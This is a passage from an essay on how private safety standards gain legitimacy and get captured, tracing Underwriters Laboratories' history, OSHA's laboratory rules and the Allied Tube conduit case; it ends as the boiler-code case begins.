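# How privately written safety standards gain and lose legitimacy, from electrical certification to AI benchmarks

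## What private safety standards are and what makes them legitimate

A private safety standard is a written rule or test that a non-governmental body issues to keep a product or activity from doing harm. Engineering societies, trade associations and insurers have all written them. They are a type of private voluntary standard, which *Literature Review on Voluntary Social and Environmental Standards and Governance* (Ha, 2012) defines as a standard that private bodies develop and adopt, and whose adoption is not mandatory. Formally, a manufacturer can ignore such a standard, but it has little or no choice if shops refuse to stock the product, insurers refuse to cover it, or a legislature copies the standard into law.

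Scholars disagree about why private bodies write so many of these rules. Many of those whom Ha reviews argue that production moved across borders, states could not or would not regulate it there, and private groups did so instead. Others reply that states were involved from the start. The sociologist Tim Bartley, for instance, counts governments among the builders of certification schemes, along with campaigners and social movements. The disagreement matters for legitimacy because a private body with government support does not have to win acceptance for its rules entirely on its own.

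### Who does what

A safety standard for extension cords, for example, specifies how thick the copper must be for a given current, how hot the plug may get under full load, and how hard a pull the cord must survive. A committee, often including many engineers from the manufacturers, writes these limits. A laboratory then runs current through a sample and reports the temperature it measures. Certification is a statement by someone other than the producer that the cord meets the standard. The certifier reads the test report, perhaps visits the factory, and licenses the manufacturer to print a symbol, called the mark, on the cord. The mark is usually the only part of this process that the buyer sees.

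Accreditors assess certifiers. The *Glossary* of StandardsPortal, a website on the American standards system, defines accreditation as a third party's formal demonstration that a body is competent to carry out specific assessment tasks, such as testing, inspection or certification. Accreditors normally check for impartiality as well. The National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995) places assessment on one level and accreditation on a second. It also lists a cheaper route, in which the manufacturer tests its own product and declares that it conforms. This route has no accreditor at the second level, and the customer decides whether to accept the declaration.

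When one organisation does several of these jobs, its interests can conflict. A body that both writes a standard and sells certification against it earns money whenever the standard spreads. Some systems keep the jobs separate. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) does not write the American National Standards but accredits the organisations that do. The title means that those organisations followed ANSI's requirements for developing a standard, so a cord that meets the standard may still be poor if the committee chose poor limits. In 2020 the International Organization for Standardization added separate entries for "impartiality" and "independence" to its international vocabulary for this field (ISO, 2020). Independence is freedom from someone else's control and impartiality is objectivity about the result, so a laboratory that no manufacturer owns can still favour the manufacturers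 who pay its fees.

### Authority and legitimacy

A standard has authority if others follow it, whatever their reasons. It has legitimacy in the eyes of those who believe its writers have a right to set the rule. Suppose a hardware chain buys most of a factory's extension cords and announces that it will take only cords that meet a certain standard. The factory's owner may think that the standard is badly drafted and that its writers are incompetent and have no right to set it, but the factory will make cords that meet it anyway. The standard then has authority over the factory without having legitimacy in the owner's eyes.

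British Columbia decided to give access to timber only to contractors who could show acceptable safety standards, both in their own operations and in those of their subcontractors. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) uses the case to illustrate that a firm needs legitimacy to enter a market. The case also illustrates that a firm need not believe in the standards it meets, since a subcontractor who regards the safety rules as paperwork has the same commercial reason to comply as one who admires them.

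A standard can also have legitimacy without authority. A committee of respected engineers might consult widely and publish a much stricter cord standard, to general praise, but no manufacturer might adopt it because a compliant cord costs twice as much. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) reports interviews with officials about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, which the United States had declined to ratify. A US State Department delegate did not question the treaty's legitimacy and said that the United States could legitimately choose not to join. Kyoto is only a partial example, since it is not a private rule and many other governments did join, but the delegate's position shows that someone can respect a rule without intending to follow it.

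Bernstein would probably not say that the hardware chain's standard has authority. In his usage, authority exists only where people defer to an institution's decisions instead of judging each one for themselves. The less demanding usage is more convenient for studying private standards because it leaves open whether the people who follow a rule also believe in it.

A body has legitimacy in the sociological sense if people believe it has the right to set the rule, and in the normative sense if it does have that right, whatever people think. It can have either kind without the other. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) draws a similar distinction in research on companies' carbon reductions, between the perception of legitimacy and an actual match between conduct and values. Greenwashing can make a company seem legitimate when its conduct doesn't match its values.

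A standards body benefits from belief in its legitimacy even when it already has obedience. If the factory complies only because the hardware chain requires it to, it will stop when the chain drops the requirement, which could happen next year. Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, adds that private regulators need other people to change their behaviour but often cannot rely on the law, so they have to create the motive in some other way. They can use payment or threats, but both are expensive to keep up.

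### Reasons for accepting a rule

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three kinds of legitimacy by why people accept something. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. The manufacturer accepts the cord standard because certified cords sell. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when people judge a body's goals or methods to be right. Cognitive legitimacy requires no judgement, because people take the thing for granted or cannot picture an alternative. Deephouse and colleagues, including Suchman, illustrate it with a saying from the 1960s, "no one ever lost their job by buying IBM". Office managers had to explain their choice of computer only if they bought another brand.

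A single body can draw on several of these at once, from different people. Black's example is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which issues a label for wood from responsibly managed forests. Consumers accept it on moral grounds, and suppliers accept it because they want to sell to those consumers. Suppliers don't have to share the consumers' moral reasons, but their interest in the label would not last long if consumers stopped caring about forests.

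That dependence fits a ranking that Black adopts from earlier research on organisations, in which pragmatic legitimacy is the least resilient kind and cognitive legitimacy the most. The ranking is plausible, but it suggests that a standards body may be most secure when nobody examines it closely, which is hardly evidence that its standards are good. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of a food company that consumers take for granted but state inspectors visit regularly. They argue that even if the company passes every inspection, its legitimacy is less secure with the inspectors than with consumers who never think to question it.

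The categories also overlap in practice. Early car makers entered endurance contests, and a car that finished won customers for its maker, vindicated the young industry and made the motor car more familiar and easier to understand. Deephouse and colleagues use the contests to warn against treating the types as strictly separate, and they add a fourth ground for acceptance, conformity with law and regulation.

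Political scientists have asked which features of a governing body people might reasonably cite when they judge it. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in making the rules, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the rules solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this left out the process in between, which she called "throughput". It covers whether decision-makers work efficiently and answer for their decisions, whether outsiders can see the process, and whether organised groups get a hearing. "Procedure" and "results" are plainer words for throughput and output.

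For the extension cord, input concerns who had a say in the standard, and whether they included electricians and householders or only the largest manufacturers. Procedure concerns whether the committee published its drafts and answered objections. Results concern whether the cords cause fires. Scharpf and Schmidt had in mind a political system with voters, so the three criteria do not transfer perfectly to private bodies. A standards committee has no electorate, and Black points out that it is often unclear on whose behalf a private transnational regulator is acting. This makes input the hardest of the three to assess, because identifying who was left out requires some idea of who should have been included.

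A body can do well on one count and badly on another. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private board of experts that writes rules for company accounts, had great practical success. The European Union incorporated its standards into European law, and the United States indicated that it would recognise them. But expertise in accountancy was not enough for either of them. According to Black, both demanded in return that the foundation in charge of the board set up a monitoring body to strengthen oversight in the public interest and represent investors more widely. This arrangement fits what Siraz (2022), in *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy*, calls conditional legitimacy, in which the judges approve but attach explicit constraints.

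Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that good procedure is indispensable but cannot substitute for input or output legitimacy. This seems especially true of safety standards. A committee that writes a standard for electrical cords has failed if cords made to that standard often cause fires, even if it keeps perfect minutes.

### Qualities that a buyer cannot check

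Results can support trust only if somebody can observe them, and for some goods the buyer cannot. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) uses the term "credence qualities" for valuable qualities that a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use and could learn about only through further, costly information. In its example, a patient recovers after having an appendix removed but still does not know whether the organ was diseased. Economists call a good with such a quality a credence good.

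An extension cord is a borderline case. Its owner cannot see whether the copper is too thin, and most owners of bad cords will never find out. But some of those cords will overheat and start fires, and investigators and insurers, who see many fires, can trace a cluster of them to one design. That gives them evidence that the standard lets bad cords through, which no single buyer would have.

Using wood or coffee doesn't show a buyer how it was produced. A plank from a stripped hillside makes the same shelf as one from a carefully managed forest, and coffee tastes the same whatever the picker earned. The evidence is in the forest or on the farm, so the buyer depends on whoever went there to look.

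If buyers cannot tell careful producers from careless ones, both get the same price, so the careful ones bear extra costs without earning more, and some of them give up. A mark that buyers trust can correct this. But the certifier's strictness is also a credence quality. A demanding label and a lax one look much alike on a packet, so a certifier that lowers its requirements, or lets the firms it governs steer them (capture), may keep its customers for a long time.

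Forestry and fair trade labels concern forests and workers that the buyer will never see, whereas a safety standard in the narrow sense protects the user, as a standard for electrical cords does. The labels are still informative because they involve the same division of labour between rule-writer, certifier and accreditor, and the same reliance on a mark. They also had to win acceptance largely without the force of law, through what *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) calls market-driven governance, which encourages compliance by tracking responsibly produced goods along the supply chain. And they show what happens to a private rule when its results are very hard to see, a problem that also affects some of the safety claims that AI developers support with benchmark scores.

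The comparison is limited because, according to Bernstein, private bodies in social and environmental fields face much stricter demands for participation and open deliberation than those in economic fields. The audience for a rule about business practice is usually a small group of firms and professionals who care mainly about performance. When a rule affects health or the environment, outsiders want a say too. A technical safety standard can move from the first situation to the second even if its text stays the same.

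### Whose acceptance counts

On Black's account, a regulator is legitimate when both those it seeks to govern and those on whose behalf it claims to govern see it as having a right to do so. For the cord, these groups are manufacturers and householders. In practice, a private body must also meet the terms of allies whose help it needs to put its rules into effect. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that issues standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. In exchange for their help, it had to give up its blacklists of non-compliant countries. A body may therefore have to give up something one audience values to satisfy another.

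People withdraw acceptance on different grounds. Deephouse and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, distinguish challenges to performance (certified cords catch fire) from challenges to values (the standard works, but for the wrong ends). A body can also lose acceptance by going beyond its original job. Black cites the legal scholar Michael Froomkin on ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet domain names. Froomkin regards it as legitimate for technical coordination but not for broader policy, because it makes decisions in private and lets few people take part. ICANN tried to fix this by modelling its procedures on those of a more trusted internet body, but Froomkin thinks this had little success.

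The history of electrical, forestry and fair trade standards can help show which of these audiences a private rule needs and what drives them away. If pragmatic acceptance is the weakest kind, as the theories suggest, firms that joined for profit should leave as soon as a cheaper label will do. If people judge mainly by results, a standard should keep its support until they can see it failing, which may take decades.

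## How electrical safety certification became authoritative

Fire insurers had reason to find out which electrical equipment was dangerous, because they paid for many of the fires it caused. American insurers had wiring rules more than a decade before they had a laboratory. According to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, adopted the New York insurers' rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued a similar set a month later. But an inspector who had to insist on sound insulation or a safe switch could not identify one by sight alone. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark now appears on billions of products, began as an attempt to settle such questions by testing.

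### Why insurers paid for tests

William Merrill studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers. He urged them to set up a laboratory to test electrical products before they went on sale, but they refused. His chance came at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, miles of new wiring ran close to flammable walls of jute and plaster, and insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought in Merrill to inspect the wiring, exhibits and fire alarms, and then wrote the policies.

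The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill deserves only part of the credit, since the organisers had also strengthened the fire brigade and the water supply, but he had met the people he needed. UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us* names two regional insurers' associations as the laboratory's first funders, and the authorised history adds some manufacturers of electrical equipment. Merrill took a room above a fire patrol station and fitted it out for about $350.

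Merrill's first report, dated 24 March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it neither burned nor absorbed water. He found that it was fireproof but did absorb water and was no good as electrical insulation. The report was right about fire, but insurers who pay only for fires have no financial reason to test for lung disease. UL and other fire experts went on to help make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and it later killed people who breathed it in.

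By 1898 the laboratory had completed about 1,000 tests and published its first list of approved fittings, according to Wernick's company history, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. In *A Symbol of Safety*, a book to which UL held the copyright, Brearley (1923) wrote that the insurers had founded the laboratory "for purposes of pure self-interest". They set premiums according to hazard, so they needed accurate test results. If the laboratory passed a switch that started fires, they would charge too little for the buildings that contained it and then pay for the damage. If it failed a safe switch, they would overcharge their policyholders.

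But the insurers' financial stake was a better safeguard against lax tests than against excessive ones, because the cost of a needlessly strict rule fell mainly on the manufacturers whose products it excluded and on the companies that had already bought those products. In 1896 the president of the National Electric Light Association, speaking for the generating stations, complained that insurers' changing rules often forced his members to throw out large stocks of material.

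Insurers also had a reason to fund testing jointly. A report on a dangerous switch was useful to every company that covered buildings, so an insurer that paid for the tests alone would have subsidised its competitors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which has no stake in UL's reputation, concludes that the insurance industry protected both American cities and its own profits by funding such laboratories.

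### From insurance terms to a national code

At first the wiring rules bound people through their insurance. An owner who disliked the terms could go uninsured, but would bear the whole loss if the building burned down and might have trouble borrowing, because business credit depended heavily on insurance. Insurers also cut premiums sharply for buildings with automatic sprinklers, but only if the sprinklers were of an approved type. By 1923, Brearley reports, UL had listed only about fifteen of the hundreds of sprinkler heads that inventors had submitted. A factory owner could install an unlisted one, but would pay the higher premium.

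Electrical companies had less room to refuse because most of their customers needed insurance. For some years, the companies had almost no say in the rules. In 1890 they met the insurers at Cape May, New Jersey, and formed a joint body to write a common code. The body produced the code, but its president never called the members together again. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules (1896) record a complaint by William Brophy, a delegate of the electric light companies, that insurers had since shut the electrical industry out of rule-making. William McDevitt, an insurance man from Philadelphia, supported him. Some of McDevitt's colleagues had opposed his earlier suggestion to invite the lighting companies to a meeting of insurers' inspectors.

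According to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*, the country had five incompatible electrical codes by 1896, which made it hard to design products for a national market. Both sides therefore had something to gain from the conference in New York that March. Insurers met with architects, fire engineers, telegraph and telephone companies, street railways and manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse. Merrill attended for the National Board.

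The outcome was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* (1897), which set specific rules. For example, ordinary indoor wire could be no thinner than No. 14 gauge, and every joint had to be soldered, even if the electrician had used a patent splicing device. The title page presents these as the Board's own "rules and requirements". The next page lists nine associations whose delegates had voted unanimously to recommend them. Three of the nine represented insurers, and none represented electricians or householders.

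In Scharpf and Schmidt's terms, the Code had more input legitimacy than earlier rules, but only for organised industries. The electrical companies were more likely to accept rules they had helped to write. Taking part also gave manufacturers a way to steer the Code, which makers of steel conduit exploited decades later in the Allied Tube affair.

Insurers kept considerable control over how the rules were applied. Many rules allowed "the Inspection Department having jurisdiction" to grant exceptions in writing, and most inspectors at the time worked for the insurance industry. So an electrician who thought a rule unreasonable usually had to persuade an inspector whose industry would pay for the damage if the electrician was wrong.

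### Local law, dealers and federal rules

The Code is a model text that becomes binding only when a state, county or city adopts it, as IEEE's *National electric code* explains. Most states have adopted some edition, often with local amendments. A city that declined would have to write and update its own electrical rules or do without any. Once the Code was adopted, builders could no longer avoid it by going without insurance, because bad wiring broke the law even in an uninsured house, and a public inspector could reject it.

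A city inspector has no practical way to flick a switch six thousand times, as UL's engineers did, but can check in seconds whether it carries a mark. Formally, only a public authority can approve a product, and UL objects when companies advertise their goods as "UL approved". UL used the word "approved" itself until 1913, when it changed to "Listed and Inspected". In practice, authorities often require a test by UL or another laboratory before approving a product.

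Dealers also had reason to look for the mark. Brearley describes a Brooklyn auction in 1922 at which a case of electrical receptacles sold for ten dollars a hundred after the auctioneer assured bidders that they were approved. The buyer then found that they were not on UL's list and protested. When the auctioneer put them up again, the best offer was four dollars. Brearley was promoting UL and no doubt picked a flattering story, but it is plausible that dealers would pay less for fittings that a contractor might refuse to install. A manufacturer could still choose not to seek a listing, but would have to accept a lower price.

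The UL mark evidently mattered less to ordinary householders. Electric irons went on sale in 1912 and sold well, although the early models frequently started fires when people left them on. UL did not list one until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed its tests. The mark had the most authority where an insurer, an inspector or a trade buyer looked for it.

Federal law then required employers to use certified equipment in some cases. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, in 1970. OSHA's early rules accepted electrical equipment if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had certified it, and gave as examples UL and Factory Mutual, the testing arm of a group of mutual insurers. Other provisions named only those two laboratories. OSHA's final rule in the Federal Register (1988) cites a provision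 that allowed only fire extinguishers listed or approved by UL or Factory Mutual on vehicles carrying explosives, so an employer who used any other extinguisher, even a good one, broke federal rules.

UL built its reputation in the market, but by 1996 legal requirements had been bringing it customers for a quarter of a century. Admirers of free enterprise sometimes leave out the law's role. The Mises Institute's *What Keeps Us Safe?* (1996), for example, praises UL as an unsung hero of the market economy.

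### How a listing works

A listing is an entry in UL's published record of products that meet its standards. The manufacturer applies, describes the product, sends as many samples as UL asks for, and pays for the tests whether or not the product passes. Engineers then try to reproduce anything that might happen to the product in use. In the 1920s they subjected sprinkler heads to thousands of sharp blows of water pressure, exposed them to acid fumes, and threw them onto a cement floor. In 1916 a test took about a month on average, and roughly half of the products passed. A pass meant that the product was adequate, and many manufacturers made products that were better than the standard required.

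Merrill set up councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, who could reject the findings of the laboratory's engineers. The director of the US Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, sat on the council in 1914.

Merrill's main point in a May 1914 address to the National Fire Protection Association was that a good sample proves little about the goods made after it. "A laboratory test of a sample ware is, of itself, insufficient," he said in the address, which Schulte (2012) reprints in full in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*. By then UL did 60 per cent of its work outside the laboratory. Its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily if necessary, tested the output, and allowed labels only on goods that matched the original sample. Manufacturers had used about 40 million labels in the previous year. In some industries UL also collected products after months or years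 of use, tested them again, and recorded their faults in monthly tables.

Merrill's argument for inspections was partly economic. He thought that without them, competition would force manufacturers to let quality slip once their products had passed the test. Credence goods in general have this problem. Factory visits let a careful manufacturer keep its standards without losing sales to a competitor that secretly used thinner copper.

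Brearley describes UL's certification procedure. UL wrote a handbook for each product, gave the manufacturer a copy, and checked the whole first batch against it before supplying any labels. Inspectors preferred to visit when goods were ready for shipment, but sometimes came unannounced. The manufacturer could not change the design, even to improve it, or move production to another factory without consulting UL. Goods that fell below the standard lost the right to the label. UL could enforce this without going to court because it controlled the supply of labels.

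The inspections found problems that manufacturers did not know about. One company with twelve plants thought its own requirements were stricter than UL's and considered the visits unnecessary. UL's inspectors discovered that some plants were ignoring the company's test methods and that none of the company's own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. Fixing this took three years. Testing a single sample for certification would have missed these faults, though follow-up inspections can also fail, as Federal Pacific's circuit breakers later showed.

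UL combined jobs that some other systems keep apart. It wrote many of its own standards, starting with one for tin-clad fire doors in 1903, and also tested and certified products against them. It may also have helped with the designs. According to the authorised history, UL took pride in not acting as consulting engineer for products that failed. Brearley, however, writes that hundreds of products owed much of their success to criticism from UL's engineers before the formal tests. One manufacturer, whose device passed after four engineers suggested changes, thanked each of them with a thousand-dollar watch, but Merrill made him take the watches back. Even without such gifts, engineers may find it harder to fail a product after suggesting changes to it.

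### How far to trust the favourable account

Most of the praise for this system comes from UL or from people it paid. Greshko (2025), in *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, credits UL with helping the public to trust many everyday technologies, but Scientific American's custom publishing division produced the article for UL Research Institutes. According to the authorised history, UL has prevented "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths. Quantifying the benefit would require comparing fires in listed and unlisted products, which neither source does. Fires might have become rarer anyway as engineers learned more about electricity.

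UL's authorised history cites the historian Scott Knowles, who is independent of UL and wrote *The Disaster Experts* (2011), for the view that Merrill's councils were an important step in the history of risk prevention in the United States. The history adds that the council members had no conflicts of interest. That is fair regarding manufacturers, since an insurance underwriter did not profit from the sale of any particular switch, but the underwriters did have an interest in keeping claims low. UL also chose which parts of Knowles's book to reprint, so the excerpts are a poor guide to his criticisms.

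Better evidence comes from people with reason to find fault. UL's most persistent opponent was Leonard Frier, who founded MET, a rival laboratory in Baltimore. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) describes their dispute from his side. Frier complained that the government had shut him out of the market, but even this sympathetic account concedes that nobody had proof that UL's disputed practices endangered anyone. This doesn't show how many fires UL prevented. But after three lawsuits, Frier had good reason to publicise a pattern of dangerous listings, and he probably would have done so if he had known of one.

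### When manufacturers became the paymasters

Insurers never covered all of UL's costs. In 1912 the president of the National Board told its members that the Board had paid for UL's buildings and equipment and charged no rent, while inventors and manufacturers paid roughly their share for tests and labels. Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49.00* reprints his remarks. The insurers' direct support ended in about 1917, and from then on manufacturers' fees funded UL.

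Both the National Board and UL had reasons to separate their finances. An official of the National Board worried about lawsuits over UL's decisions, which had already involved wire, hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill wanted outsiders to stop thinking of UL as a tool of the insurers, and he objected to press notices that exaggerated the Board's contribution. The separation probably made UL more acceptable to manufacturers, but it also made UL dependent on the firms whose products it judged.

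Several things limited the damage. Manufacturers paid whether they passed or failed, so UL earned no extra for a pass and might be paid again to retest a product that failed. Insurers also remained involved in UL. A manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired its board from 1921 to 1938, other insurance men filled the councils, and insurers kept using UL's lists to set premiums. If UL had started to pass dangerous products, insurers would have paid for the fires and might have stopped relying on the lists, and the label would then have lost much of its value to manufacturers. UL therefore still had a weaker form of the original incentive, as long as insurers kept watching and manufacturers cared what they thought.

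UL's dominance also helped, because a manufacturer who found its tests too strict had few other places to go. *Lenny and Goliath* reports that even in 1995, UL had at least 80 per cent of the market for listing electrical appliances and well over 90 per cent for components. But customers without an alternative also have to put up with high prices and long waits. Once federal rules required a mark from UL or Factory Mutual, manufacturers needed one regardless of what insurers thought of it, which further weakened the insurers' check.

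### Opening the market to rivals

Frier wanted MET to certify electrical products for workplaces. OSHA's phrase "such as, but not limited to" seemed to leave room for other laboratories, but OSHA gave them no way to qualify. It published a procedure in 1973 but never put it into effect. MET applied in 1974. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices anti-competitive conduct, complained to OSHA in 1976 and 1977. MET sued in 1982 and won a settlement, but OSHA did not carry it out, so MET sued again in 1987. A federal judge accused the agency of "foot dragging" and gave it 120 days to act.

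The resulting rule of April 1988 removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and set up a programme to recognise competent laboratories. UL's representative had told OSHA's hearing in 1984, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." To gain recognition, a laboratory must have suitable equipment and staff, and fair procedures for complaints. It must also inspect factory production, check in the field that manufacturers use its mark properly, and be completely independent of the manufacturers, sellers and employers concerned. OSHA in effect put much of what Merrill had recommended in 1914 into a federal rule.

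OSHA at first recognised UL and Factory Mutual temporarily, for five years, without requiring them to qualify. It then let the arrangement continue, so MET sued a third time. Meanwhile UL had begun programmes that let it accept manufacturers' own test results. OSHA's lead auditor warned in an internal memo that some of these appeared to go beyond the rules, but OSHA could hardly shut down UL, which certified billions of dollars' worth of goods. In March 1995 OSHA issued an interpretation that let laboratories use manufacturers' data under certain conditions, as long as the laboratory made the final decision. Manufacturers still could not certify their own products. A notice in the Federal Register (1995) dealt with UL's formal recognition that June.

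Competition let manufacturers get several quotes, lowered prices and shortened testing times. It also let a manufacturer unhappy with one laboratory try another. OSHA's rule limits this by requiring every laboratory to use a recognised test standard or get OSHA's agreement to a different one. But the rule requires factory and field inspections only "to the extent needed" for each product, and largely leaves the laboratory to judge how much is needed. A laboratory that wants to attract customers can therefore save money on inspections without changing the test standard. OSHA saw no evidence that opening the market would make workers less safe, and *Lenny and Goliath* reports no harm in the first seven years, although that is a short period for wiring that may stay in a wall for decades.

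UL's use of manufacturers' data may have been a response to new competition, or simply a way to handle a huge volume of work. Either way, it moved some of the testing back to the manufacturers, who had the most to gain from a pass, and made UL's review of the data much more important.

### From nonprofit to listed company

UL had been a nonprofit corporation since 1936, and in 1954 it won a tax ruling that confirmed its status as an organisation testing for public safety. On 1 January 2012 it moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit subsidiary, UL LLC, according to doc.surf's *UL safety organization*. A further reorganisation in 2022 produced three bodies. UL Solutions is the for-profit business that tests and certifies products, UL Standards & Engagement is a nonprofit that writes standards, and UL Research Institutes is a nonprofit that does research. According to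 Greshko, the reorganisation made $1.8 billion available for research.

The 2012 move to a for-profit subsidiary was a smaller change than it sounds, because the nonprofit already depended on manufacturers' fees. It had sales of $351.5 million in 1997 and good reason to want more. But a nonprofit has no owners who can demand a share of the surplus, so its managers can pay for extra factory visits without having to justify the lower profit to owners. In a for-profit subsidiary, the same decision reduces the parent's income, although here the parent was itself a nonprofit with a safety mission.

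UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that writes the standards, sold some of its shares in the listing but kept control of the company. It therefore has a financial interest in how many manufacturers pay for tests against its standards. The separation into three bodies may protect the engineers from commercial pressure in their daily work, but it does not remove that interest.

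Outside shareholders have some reason to want honest tests, since a scandal could destroy the value of the mark. But a lenient test earns its fee immediately, while the scandal may come years later, after many of those shareholders have sold. The insurers who paid for Merrill's laboratory faced the consequences of a bad switch sooner, because they received the claim as soon as the building burned.

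## Capture of a standard by the firms it governs

A rule is captured when the firms it governs steer it away from its public purpose and towards their own interests. The manufacturers who paid UL's fees had a motive to influence it, but a motive alone is not capture. Scholars developed the idea of capture to explain government agencies, so it needs some adjustment to fit a private committee.

### From Stigler to a stricter test

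The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is usually acquired by an industry and works mainly for its benefit. Firms want subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against newcomers and handicaps on substitute products, and politicians can supply these in return for votes and money. The public loses more in total than the industry gains, but each person loses too little to organise against it. In an example close to private standards, Stigler said that building unions had used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials.

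A theory that predicts captured standards will benefit established firms makes capture easy to allege. Suppose a committee raises the minimum thickness of copper in extension cords. The largest manufacturers already use thick copper, so the change costs them nothing and shuts out competitors that sell cheaper cords. This gain is what we would expect from a captured committee, but thicker copper may also prevent fires, so an honest committee might have made the same change.

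Carpenter and Moss (2013), in the *Introduction* to a book on regulatory capture, note that observers often blame capture when regulation disappoints them. Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, is harder to satisfy. It requires an industry, by its own intent and action, to repeatedly or consistently turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, either in the text of a rule or in its application. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show what the rule was for, that it moved away from that purpose, and that the industry intentionally caused the change.

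The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests looking for it in the statutes Congress has passed. A private committee has no statute to consult, but its standard usually has a declared purpose, such as preventing electrical fires. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. In a book chapter, Moss and Carpenter reject the older view that powerful firms always get the rules they want and the public interest always loses completely.

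By this criterion, relying on an industry's knowledge is not in itself capture. If a manufacturer's engineer shows that a rival's plug overheats, and independent tests agree, a committee that bans the plug has done its job, even though the engineer's employer profits. A harmful standard doesn't prove capture either, because a laboratory can overlook a danger, as UL did with asbestos, without any manufacturer steering it. Gaming also differs from capture, because the rule stays the same and a firm passes the test without having the quality the test should measure.

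### The vote on plastic conduit

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all conduit on the American market was steel. Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, made a plastic version from polyvinyl chloride (PVC). In 1978 the company asked the National Fire Protection Association, the private body that published the National Electrical Code, to approve the product. Approval required a decision by a panel of specialists and then a vote of the members at the annual meeting. The panel refused at first but agreed in December 1979.

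Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met other steel companies to plan how to win the members' vote. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) reprints the Supreme Court's account of what followed. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its May 1980 meeting in Boston, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied alone recruited 155, including sales agents and the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits gave a reason for opposing the product, and few had the documents they needed to follow the discussion. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, but would have passed by more than two to one without the recruits.

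Carlon sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's consensus process and awarded Carlon $3.8 million, which the law triples. But the trial judge set the verdict aside under the Noerr doctrine, which lets companies lobby jointly for laws that hurt their competitors. The doctrine comes from a 1961 case in which railroads ran a deceptive publicity campaign against truckers. Allied argued that it had been lobbying too, because states copied the Code into law. By its count, 26 adopted the Code word for word and 19 with amendments.

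An appeals court rejected this argument, and in June 1988 the Supreme Court did too, by seven votes to two. According to the official summary of *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a private association whose members have economic reasons to restrain competition is not a legislature, even if legislatures routinely adopt its work. Allied had followed the letter of the association's rules, but this was no defense, because an association cannot make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that fail to guard against bias.

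The ruling covered the harm that the Code did without the force of law. Private laboratories, insurers, inspectors and contractors all followed the Code, so Carlon could lose sales even where no law required anyone to obey it. The case made members liable for packing a standards body, but it imposed no liability on the association. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* records that Carlon had named the association as a defendant and then dropped it before the trial.

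The episode may not meet Carpenter and Moss's test, despite the walkie-talkies. The steel companies clearly changed the result, but they may not have turned the Code away from safety. The two sides disputed this before the U.S. Supreme Court, as the transcript of argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) shows. Allied's lawyer said both lower courts had accepted that there was scientific evidence of danger to life when the plastic burned. Justice Scalia pointed out that the jury had found the steel companies' safety worries at least partly sincere. Carlon's lawyer replied that the companies had also conceded a commercial motive. By 1984 the Code allowed the product, but only in buildings of up to three storeys, and he said that limit was gone by 1987.

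So a vote to approve the conduit without limits in 1980 might have been a mistake. The steel companies' conduct was still objectionable, because their recruits would have voted no whatever the evidence showed, and if the outcome was right on safety, that was luck. The exclusion came from one packed meeting and lasted for roughly one edition of the Code, whereas Carpenter and Moss require a repeated or consistent shift. It is fair to call this the capture of a decision, but it doesn't show that the steel industry controlled the Code.

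### The letter about boilers

A heating boiler can explode if it runs low on water while the burner is on. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay in the mid-1960s. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

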